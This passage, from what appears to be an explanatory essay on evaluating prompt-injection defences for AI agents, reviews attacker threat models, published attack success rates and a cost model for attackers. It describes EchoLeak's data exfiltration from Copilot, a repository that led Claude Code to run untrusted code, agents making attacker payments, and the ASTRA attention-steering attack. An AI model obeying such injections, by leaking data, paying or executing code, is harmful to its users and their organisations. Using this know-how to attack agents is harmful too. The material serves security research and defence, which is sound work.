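One test used 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, chosen because they had worked on several models. A single attack succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. In the scenarios where agents call tools, which are the most like the clerk's assistant, no attack succeeded even within 15 attempts. Among other companies' models, the lowest success rate within 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

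The test left out models that participants had attacked directly, because injections tailored to a model work better on that model. The test's attacker therefore resembles an outsider who has collected good injections but never practised on the target.

The attackers in the other tests had prepared more specifically. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, improves its injections by trial and error. The safeguards in the last column are classifiers that inspect what the tools return before the model acts on it. The browser test adds a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

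| Setting | How the attacker prepared | Attempts per scenario | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Trained on the same 40 scenarios, against earlier Claude models | 200 | 9.26% of attempts; 31 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Trained on the same 40 scenarios, for longer and on more varied attacks | 200 | 56.87%; 38 scenarios | 12.80%; 36 scenarios |
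| Operating a screen | Optimised on the same 14 scenarios | 200 | 0.07%; 2 scenarios | 0.07%; 2 scenarios |
| Browser | Attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 scenarios | 0%; no scenarios |

The published rates for this product thus range from under 0.1% to almost 57%. Anthropic describes the coding and screen tests as deliberately permissive, because the attacker trains on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the target's setup, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. The browser test is closer to the grey-box case because its attacks came from an older model, but its designers made sure the agent always encountered the injection.

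The coding figures also include responses from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1 when a classifier flags a request as possible hacking. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, and neither did any of the 2,826 it answered in the test with the stronger attacker.

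This does not prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest, because the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous injections. Because the classifier diverts some injections, an attacker who correctly identifies the product can still be wrong about which model will read the injection.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) tested a much simpler attacker, which had no feedback and used one fixed message template on every model. Reflection planted the message, written to look like it came from the user, in tasks adapted from AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. The attack succeeded against Beam, Reflection's open-weight model, in 3.1% of the AgentDojo cases and 3.6% of the AgentDyn cases. On the AgentDojo cases, its success rate against other open-weight models ranged from 0% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) to 43.4% (Inkling 1T).

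Reflection's agent software includes a short policy telling the model to ignore instructions in tool outputs. With this policy, the rates for Beam fell to 0.3% and zero. But the report includes the policy in full, so anyone attacking the product can read it and design attacks to get past it. The test did not include such an attacker, and Reflection says its figures do not measure resistance to one.

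Gray Swan tested Beam with Shade, an attacker that searches for better injections. It replayed 85 recorded agent sessions, placing injections only where an outsider could plausibly write, and Shade made up to 200 attempts on each. Individual attempts seldom worked, but a persistent search could find a successful injection in most sessions. Since Gray Swan had trained this version of Shade on Claude models, an attacker trained on Beam might do better.

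For the clerk's company, the 3% figure applies to a stranger who sends one stock message, and the search result applies to someone who can keep trying on the same case. An outsider who has practised on a bought copy is somewhere between the two, and neither developer's figures cover this attacker directly.

### Repeated attempts

A low rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of eventual success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

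P_n = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the competition's lowest success rate, 0.5%, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39). At the highest, 8.5%, ten attempts would give a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59).

These figures depend on the assumption that attempts are independent, which Anthropic's results let us check. Each row below shows how many scenarios we would expect the attacker to break with 200 independent attempts at each, given the measured success rate per attempt. "Safeguards" again means the classifiers that inspect tool results.

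| Model and test | Success per attempt | Scenarios broken if attempts were independent | Scenarios actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, coding, no safeguards | 9.26% | 40 of 40 | 31 |
| Fable 5.1, coding, safeguards | 2.05% | 39 of 40 | 18 |
| Opus 5, coding, safeguards | 0.39% | 22 of 40 | 11 |
| Sonnet 5, coding, no safeguards | 0.3% | 18 of 40 | 7 |
| Fable 5, operating a screen, no safeguards | 2.50% | 14 of 14 | 6 |

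The formula predicts far too many successes in every row, and also for the Claude Opus 4.6 results that VentureBeat reported. On the graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed 86% of the time, but the actual rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%.

The main reason is probably that some cases are much easier than others. Suppose p varies from case to case. The chance of at least one success in n attempts at a randomly chosen case is then

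1 − E[(1 − p)ⁿ] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[p])ⁿ

where E is the average over cases. The right-hand side is what we get by putting the average rate into the simple formula. It can never be too low, because (1 − p)ⁿ is a convex function of p, and the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average.

For example, if half of all assistants obey 1% of injections and the other half obey none, the average rate is still 0.5%. After 100 attempts, the chance of success against a randomly chosen assistant is 32%, while the simple formula gives 39%. After 500 attempts, it is just under 50%, while the formula gives 92%, because more attempts can't help against the assistants that never obey.

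The injections also differ in quality. When the competition's organisers reran successful attacks on the same model, at least half of those on Claude and GPT models worked again. That is a far higher success rate than the average attempt had, which suggests that success depends largely on the text and only partly on luck. An outsider who sends the clerk the same failed email 100 times should therefore not expect a 39% chance of success.

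An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, but the accounts outsider gets no such feedback. Learning also had no clear general effect in the competition, where the number of successes on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Several models had a steeper stretch, perhaps after somebody found a good template.

If each assistant has a 0.5% chance of obeying, an outsider who sends the same email to 1,000 companies can expect five successes on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if the companies all use the same product with the same settings, the email might work on a large share of them or on none. Anthropic similarly warns that an attacker does not have to choose a victim, because one email can go to a thousand inboxes.

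### Injections found on the web

Tests measure what attackers could do, and evidence from the web shows some of the real attacks. Google crawled web pages and found that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The security company Forcepoint described ten injections it found on live sites. Zscaler, another security company, investigated a campaign to get agents to pay the attacker and reported that 4 of 26 models made payments.

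These web attackers are closer to black-box attackers than the accounts outsider is, because text on a public page has to work on any agent that visits.

Zscaler's result shows that such an attacker can succeed while knowing little about the target. If visiting agents were spread evenly across the 26 models, about 15% would run on one of the four that paid. The real share could be much lower if those four are seldom used, and an agent can pay only if somebody has given it the means to. The result also counts models rather than victims, so it is little help in estimating how much money the campaign made.

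The web evidence has a larger gap for the grey-box attacker because crawlers collect only public pages. An injection written for one accounts department would arrive in a private inbox and not be counted. We therefore can't conclude that well-informed attacks are rare from the crude injections found on public pages.

### EchoLeak

Researchers who report flaws in named products come closer to the grey-box attacker. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's mail and company files. An attacker could email an injection to an employee. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot might retrieve the email along with confidential documents. The injection could then make Copilot include private information in a web address that the employee's browser loaded automatically, sending the information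 to the attacker without a click.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers, so the case is evidence only of what an attacker could have done.

The researchers needed neither the model's weights nor the employee's question. Because they did not know the question, they made the email cover many subjects so that a search was more likely to return it. They also did not need to know what the confidential documents said, because Copilot, like the model in the Gemini tests, could pick out the sensitive parts itself.

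The researchers did need a detailed understanding of Microsoft's defences. Copilot had a classifier to detect injections, a filter for outside links and a restriction on which sites the browser would load images from. The attack had to get past all three, and the researchers presumably learned how by experimenting with their own Copilot accounts.

Their position almost exactly matches that of Shaw's adaptive attacker, and the case suggests that the grey-box attacker is realistic as well as a convenient assumption for tests. The missing information did not stop the attack, and the most valuable knowledge was the kind an attacker can gain by working patiently on a commercial product.

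### A repository that takes over Claude Code

*The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) describes a similar case. The pseudonymous researcher prepared a code repository that appeared to contain only a simple README file. The user asked Claude Code, running on Claude Fable 5, to summarise it. In some runs, the agent then executed untrusted code without asking the user.

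The researcher ran the attack ten times. In two runs, the agent inspected the code carefully and refused to execute it. Anthropic's safety classifiers reacted in four, and the other four succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8 ran the code more reliably. This is a problem for Anthropic because the same model answered the diverted requests in the company's September tests.

veganmosfet controlled both sides of the experiment, writing the repository and typing the user's request. On paper, that is complete knowledge of the request, but it was worth little here, since anyone who publishes a repository can guess that somebody will ask an agent to summarise it. The researcher also knew the product and the model, and could watch the agent's behaviour and adjust the attack between versions. An ordinary customer could do the same.

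We can't infer from either case how often such attacks succeed in general, because researchers publish the ones that work. The rate of four successes in ten is also for one finished attack, while the competition's figures include failed drafts.

Testing on a private copy of the agent is a better guide to what will work on a victim in the repository attack than in EchoLeak. The repository attack needs only a common request from the victim and a computer that runs the agent, so an injection that works on the researcher's machine has a good chance of working on a stranger's. EchoLeak worked only if the agent retrieved the email alongside something worth stealing. The accounts outsider's attack is closer to EchoLeak in this respect.

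## Why assume grey-box rather than black-box or white-box access?

No published test matches the accounts outsider exactly, so researchers have to choose between giving the attacker too much knowledge, which makes an agent look less safe than it is, and giving too little, which makes it look safer than it is.

Which error is worse depends on what the researchers want to show. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while its designer has to show that no attack works. An attack is therefore most worrying when it needs little knowledge, while researchers make the strongest case for a defence by showing that it holds against an attacker who knows a lot.

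### Kerckhoffs's principle and the white-box attacker

The argument for white-box tests comes from cryptography. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher's design must not need to be secret, and should cause no trouble if the enemy obtained it. Only the key had to stay secret, and users had to be able to change it at will. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the rule to "the enemy knows the system".

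The reasons for assuming grey-box access are practical. Many people handle a widely used design, so it tends to leak, as the source code of Claude Code did. Replacing a whole design also takes much more time and money than replacing a key.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences for machine-learning models, recommends assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. It recommends this even for black-box tests, because nobody can reasonably expect to keep an algorithm secret. Nasr and colleagues extend the argument to computing power, and would not call a defence truly secure if a cluster of ordinary chips could break it in a day.

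### What is an agent's key?

Kerckhoffs's principle allows the defender one secret, the key, which should be hard to guess and easy to change. Anyone who applies the principle to an agent has to decide what serves as the key.

Nobody can guess a model's weights, but changing them requires retraining the model. The vendor can easily change its system prompt, but the prompt often leaks. The clerk's request changes constantly, but an attacker can easily guess it. If the clerk made 20 kinds of request equally often, the kind of request would have only log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of secrecy, while a modern cipher key has 128 or more.

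A random value generated for each request is the closest equivalent to a cryptographic key. FATH's tags are an example, and its eight-character tags hold 32 bits. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* allows a defender to keep such values secret, provided the attacker knows how the system generates them. Athalye and colleagues followed the same rule when they attacked defences that used randomness.

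But a tag can't protect an agent the way a key protects a cipher, because the model may obey an injection that doesn't contain the correct tag. Passwords do work as keys, but they control who can write to the company's document store, not what the model does with the text it reads there. So Kerckhoffs's principle, applied strictly, lets an agent's defender hide very little from an attacker.

### How much full access adds

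*May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets et al., 2025) tests an attacker of this kind, who has the model's weights, knows about any filters around it, and can read the entire prompt, including the user's request. The paper calls this knowledge of the prompt "often unrealistic" but assumes it because it allows the strongest possible attack.

Pandya and colleagues attacked SecAlign and StruQ, two defences that train a model to ignore instructions in text marked as data. In earlier white-box tests, GCG, the gradient method that Hofer and colleagues also used, had almost never succeeded against SecAlign. Pandya and colleagues suspected that GCG was making poor use of the weights, so they compared it on 50 examples with a version that picked its candidate tokens at random, using the same number of steps and candidates. Averaged over several runs, the difference was close to zero.

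Their own method, ASTRA, uses the weights to redirect the model's attention. Before generating a token, each of the model's many attention heads divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far. ASTRA searches for extra tokens that shift this weight onto the attacker's instruction. For a single output token, it minimises

L = Σ_h w_h (1 − Σ_{j∈J} A_h(j))

- h is an attention head.
- J is the set of tokens that make up the attacker's instruction.
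- A_h(j) is the attention that head h gives to token j.
- w_h is larger for heads whose attention has more effect on the output the attacker wants.

L reaches zero when every attention head that counts toward it attends only to the attacker's instruction. ASTRA then uses the result as the starting point for GCG. The table shows each method's success rate against SecAlign on two models.

| Extra tokens allowed | Llama-3, GCG | Llama-3, ASTRA | Mistral, GCG | Mistral, ASTRA |
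|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

Each figure comes from 40 examples, and the attacker only had to make the model print a particular word, so these rates don't show how often an agent would draft a false payment. Some of the gain from a larger budget may come from having text on both sides of the instruction, since the first 20 tokens all followed it and the others preceded it. When Hofer and colleagues tested 30 tokens on a small model, the attack succeeded about 14% of the time with the tokens split between the two sides, 8% with all of them before the instruction and 3% with all of them after it.

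ASTRA's results weaken a common objection to white-box tests, that the extra access doesn't help. ASTRA had the same access as GCG and did better in every comparison. Hofer and colleagues got better results without the weights than with gradients, but Athalye and colleagues treat such a result as a sign that the white-box attack is weak.

A more serious objection is that full access does not guarantee a strong attack. SecAlign passed one white-box test and then failed another. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. Vendors also keep the weights of Claude, GPT and Gemini private, so outside researchers can't run white-box tests on agents built on these models.

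### Black-box tests and real attackers

A successful black-box attack is hard to dismiss because the attacker needs so little information. *MIRAGE* compares the assumptions behind 12 earlier attacks on RAG systems. Seven required gradients, and 11 required the attacker to know the user's question or at least its topic. Developers could reasonably doubt that anyone would have this information about their system, but that objection doesn't apply to the attack in *MIRAGE*, which requires none of it.

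Black-box tests also suit attackers who plant text on public web pages without knowing which agents will visit. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) classifies indirect prompt injection in general as a black-box threat.

There is some evidence that real attackers use simple methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that research on attacking machine learning has drifted away from practice. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and the pages in a small sample of the rest used tricks that have been known for decades.

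This does not show that attackers never use gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove it either way, and an attack that fooled the detector completely would not have been among the pages it classified with low confidence.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who worked on AI in industry, conducted between April and July 2023. Of these, 75.5% said that outsiders had no access to their model. Only 4.1% described a system that outsiders could attack with full access to the model at the time of use. The share rose to 34.6% when the attacker did not need the model itself. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker.

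The survey relies on what people said about their own systems and measures access rather than attacks. It also predates most of today's agents, and the researchers did not recruit people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. So it is good evidence of a gap between research and practice in 2023, but weak evidence of what an outsider can learn about an AI assistant now.

The main problem with the black-box assumption is that the accounts outsider already knows something about the assistant. Vendors publish what their products can do, so a test whose attacker doesn't know that the assistant can prepare payments would understate the risk. Knowledge of the victim's work may matter just as much. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues examined, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not see inside, and the first- and third-placed teams relied entirely on their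 knowledge of phishing. The outsider's equivalent would be knowing what a supplier's invoice looks like and how companies handle a change of bank details.

Black-box tests often assume too much about what the attacker can see. Both kinds of black-box access that Nasr and colleagues define let the attacker send the model any input and see what it returns. The accounts outsider gets no such feedback. In the practitioner survey, 7.4% of respondents described a system that takes input from outsiders and shows them nothing. Grosse and colleagues want more research on attacks that work when the attacker can't see the model's output.

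Even where outsiders could query a system, the number of queries allowed seldom matched the number that attacks in the research needed. Of 11 black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared with their survey, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. Most of the rest allowed none, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number.

### The grey-box attacker and the cost of an attack

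The grey-box assumption suits attackers who choose their victims, such as the accounts outsider or a malicious colleague of the clerk. Grey-box tests are also practical. They don't need the model's weights, so researchers can run them on closed models as customers use them. When Hofer and colleagues wrote an injection for a single known task, searching took about 0.6 hours per run and the gradient method about 1.5 hours on a high-end chip. A fixed set of injections takes even less time, because researchers can reuse it on every model.

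Apruzzese and colleagues also make an economic argument. People don't launch attacks that cost more than they bring in, so a defence that only stops attackers with limited knowledge is still worth having, especially as such attackers are the more common kind. Suppose an outsider spends F on studying a product and c on each email, and gains V from each success. If each email has a chance p of succeeding, attacking n companies pays on average only if

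n × p × V > F + n × c

As an invented example, let F be $5,000, c $1, V $10,000 and p 2.4%. An attack on one company would bring in $240 on average and cost $5,001. With 21 companies, the outsider would break even, because they only have to study the product once. A defence that relies on the attacker's ignorance may therefore protect an assistant built for one company quite well but would do much less for a product that thousands of companies use.

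Researchers rarely publish the figures needed for this calculation. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks or defences in machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time. The number of queries is a poor substitute. In the phishing contest, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first.

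### The trouble with a vague label

The term "grey-box" covers too many kinds of attacker. An attacker may or may not know each of the ten items that describe an agent, such as its tools, defence and system prompt, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. As many as 1,022 of these could count as grey-box, all except the fully white-box and fully black-box cases. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the boundary also varies between older papers. One paper they quote uses "white-box" for an attacker who has the model but not its training data, while another uses "grey-box" for a similar attacker.

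This vagueness lets researchers choose an attacker who makes their defence look stronger than it is. For example, the designer of a defence based on secret delimiters could tell the attacker the product, the model and every tool schema, and withhold only the delimiters. That attacker would seem well informed and fit the definition of grey-box, but would lack the one fact needed to break the defence.

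However an evaluation defines "grey-box", it is safer to include at least one test in which the attacker knows whatever the defence depends on. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker this knowledge in a test of the MELON defence, the attack succeeded considerably more often.

### Does the attacker know the system prompt?

Researchers disagree most about whether the attacker knows the system prompt. Hofer and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle and give their attacker the prompt templates. Pandya and colleagues give theirs the whole prompt. The attackers in *TopicAttack*, *MIRAGE* and Shaw's tests do not know it, and Chen and colleagues' attacker nominally does not either.

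Other papers limit what the attacker can change but leave open whether the attacker can read the system prompt. In *AgentSecBench* (2026), the attacker can write retrieved content and tool outputs but cannot edit the system prompt or the defence's code. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* also rules out changes to the prompt.

Both sides are partly right. It makes sense to assume the attacker has the vendor's part of the prompt, but an outsider would normally have to guess what the clerk's company added.

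The choice of access level matters most when the prompt contains the defence. If the prompt tells the model to ignore instructions in emails, hiding the prompt from the attacker also hides the defence, which is the kind of secrecy Kerckhoffs warned against. When the defence is a separate program, hiding the prompt may matter less, because the model can supply many of the details the attacker lacks.

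### Choosing an attacker for each purpose

A grey-box attacker modelled on someone who might plausibly attack the company is the best choice for estimating its present risk. For the accounts outsider, testers would write the injections using public documents and a separate copy of the assistant. They would then try them on requests and records not used in preparation, without giving the attacker feedback. A black-box attacker is more realistic if the main concern is text on public web pages.

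Certifying a defence requires assuming a much stronger attacker, who knows the entire defence and the system prompt, and has the weights if they are public. The defender should hide only values the system generates afresh, such as random tags. Grosse and colleagues advise against relying on settings that are easy to change, such as a limit on queries.

Pandya and colleagues also recommend testing at several budgets, because a strong defence should get only slightly worse as the attacker's budget grows. Against SecAlign on Llama-3, 20% of ASTRA's attacks succeeded with 20 extra tokens and 72.5% with 35. An email has room for thousands of tokens. A defence that passes such a test could still fail against a better attack later.

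To compare models, testers should attack them all in the same way, even if the attacker is not very realistic. White-box attacks are unsuitable because they can't be run on closed models. Fixed injections are convenient but may work best on the models used to develop them. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* advises caution about comparisons based on Gray Swan's automated attacker, partly because Gray Swan trained it on Claude models. A model may also behave unexpectedly when it continues a recorded session that another model began. It would be fairer to let the attacker adapt to each model, with the same number of attempts and the same feedback for every model.

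### What a paper should state

The 2026 survey of threats to agents describes each attacker by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. These are useful headings, but "black-box" is too short an answer under "knowledge". A paper that reports an attack success rate should state:

- which action counts as a success, and how the test checks for it
- which sources the attacker can write to, under whose name, and whether they can change existing text or only add to it
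- whether the planted text works once or remains in a document store or the agent's memory
- which of the ten items the attacker knows, with separate entries for the vendor's prompt and the company's own instructions
- what the defence has to keep secret, and the success rate once the attacker knows it
- whether the attacker practises on the target, a copy or another model, and what they can see when they do
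- the limits on attempts, length of injection, computing time, money and hours of human work
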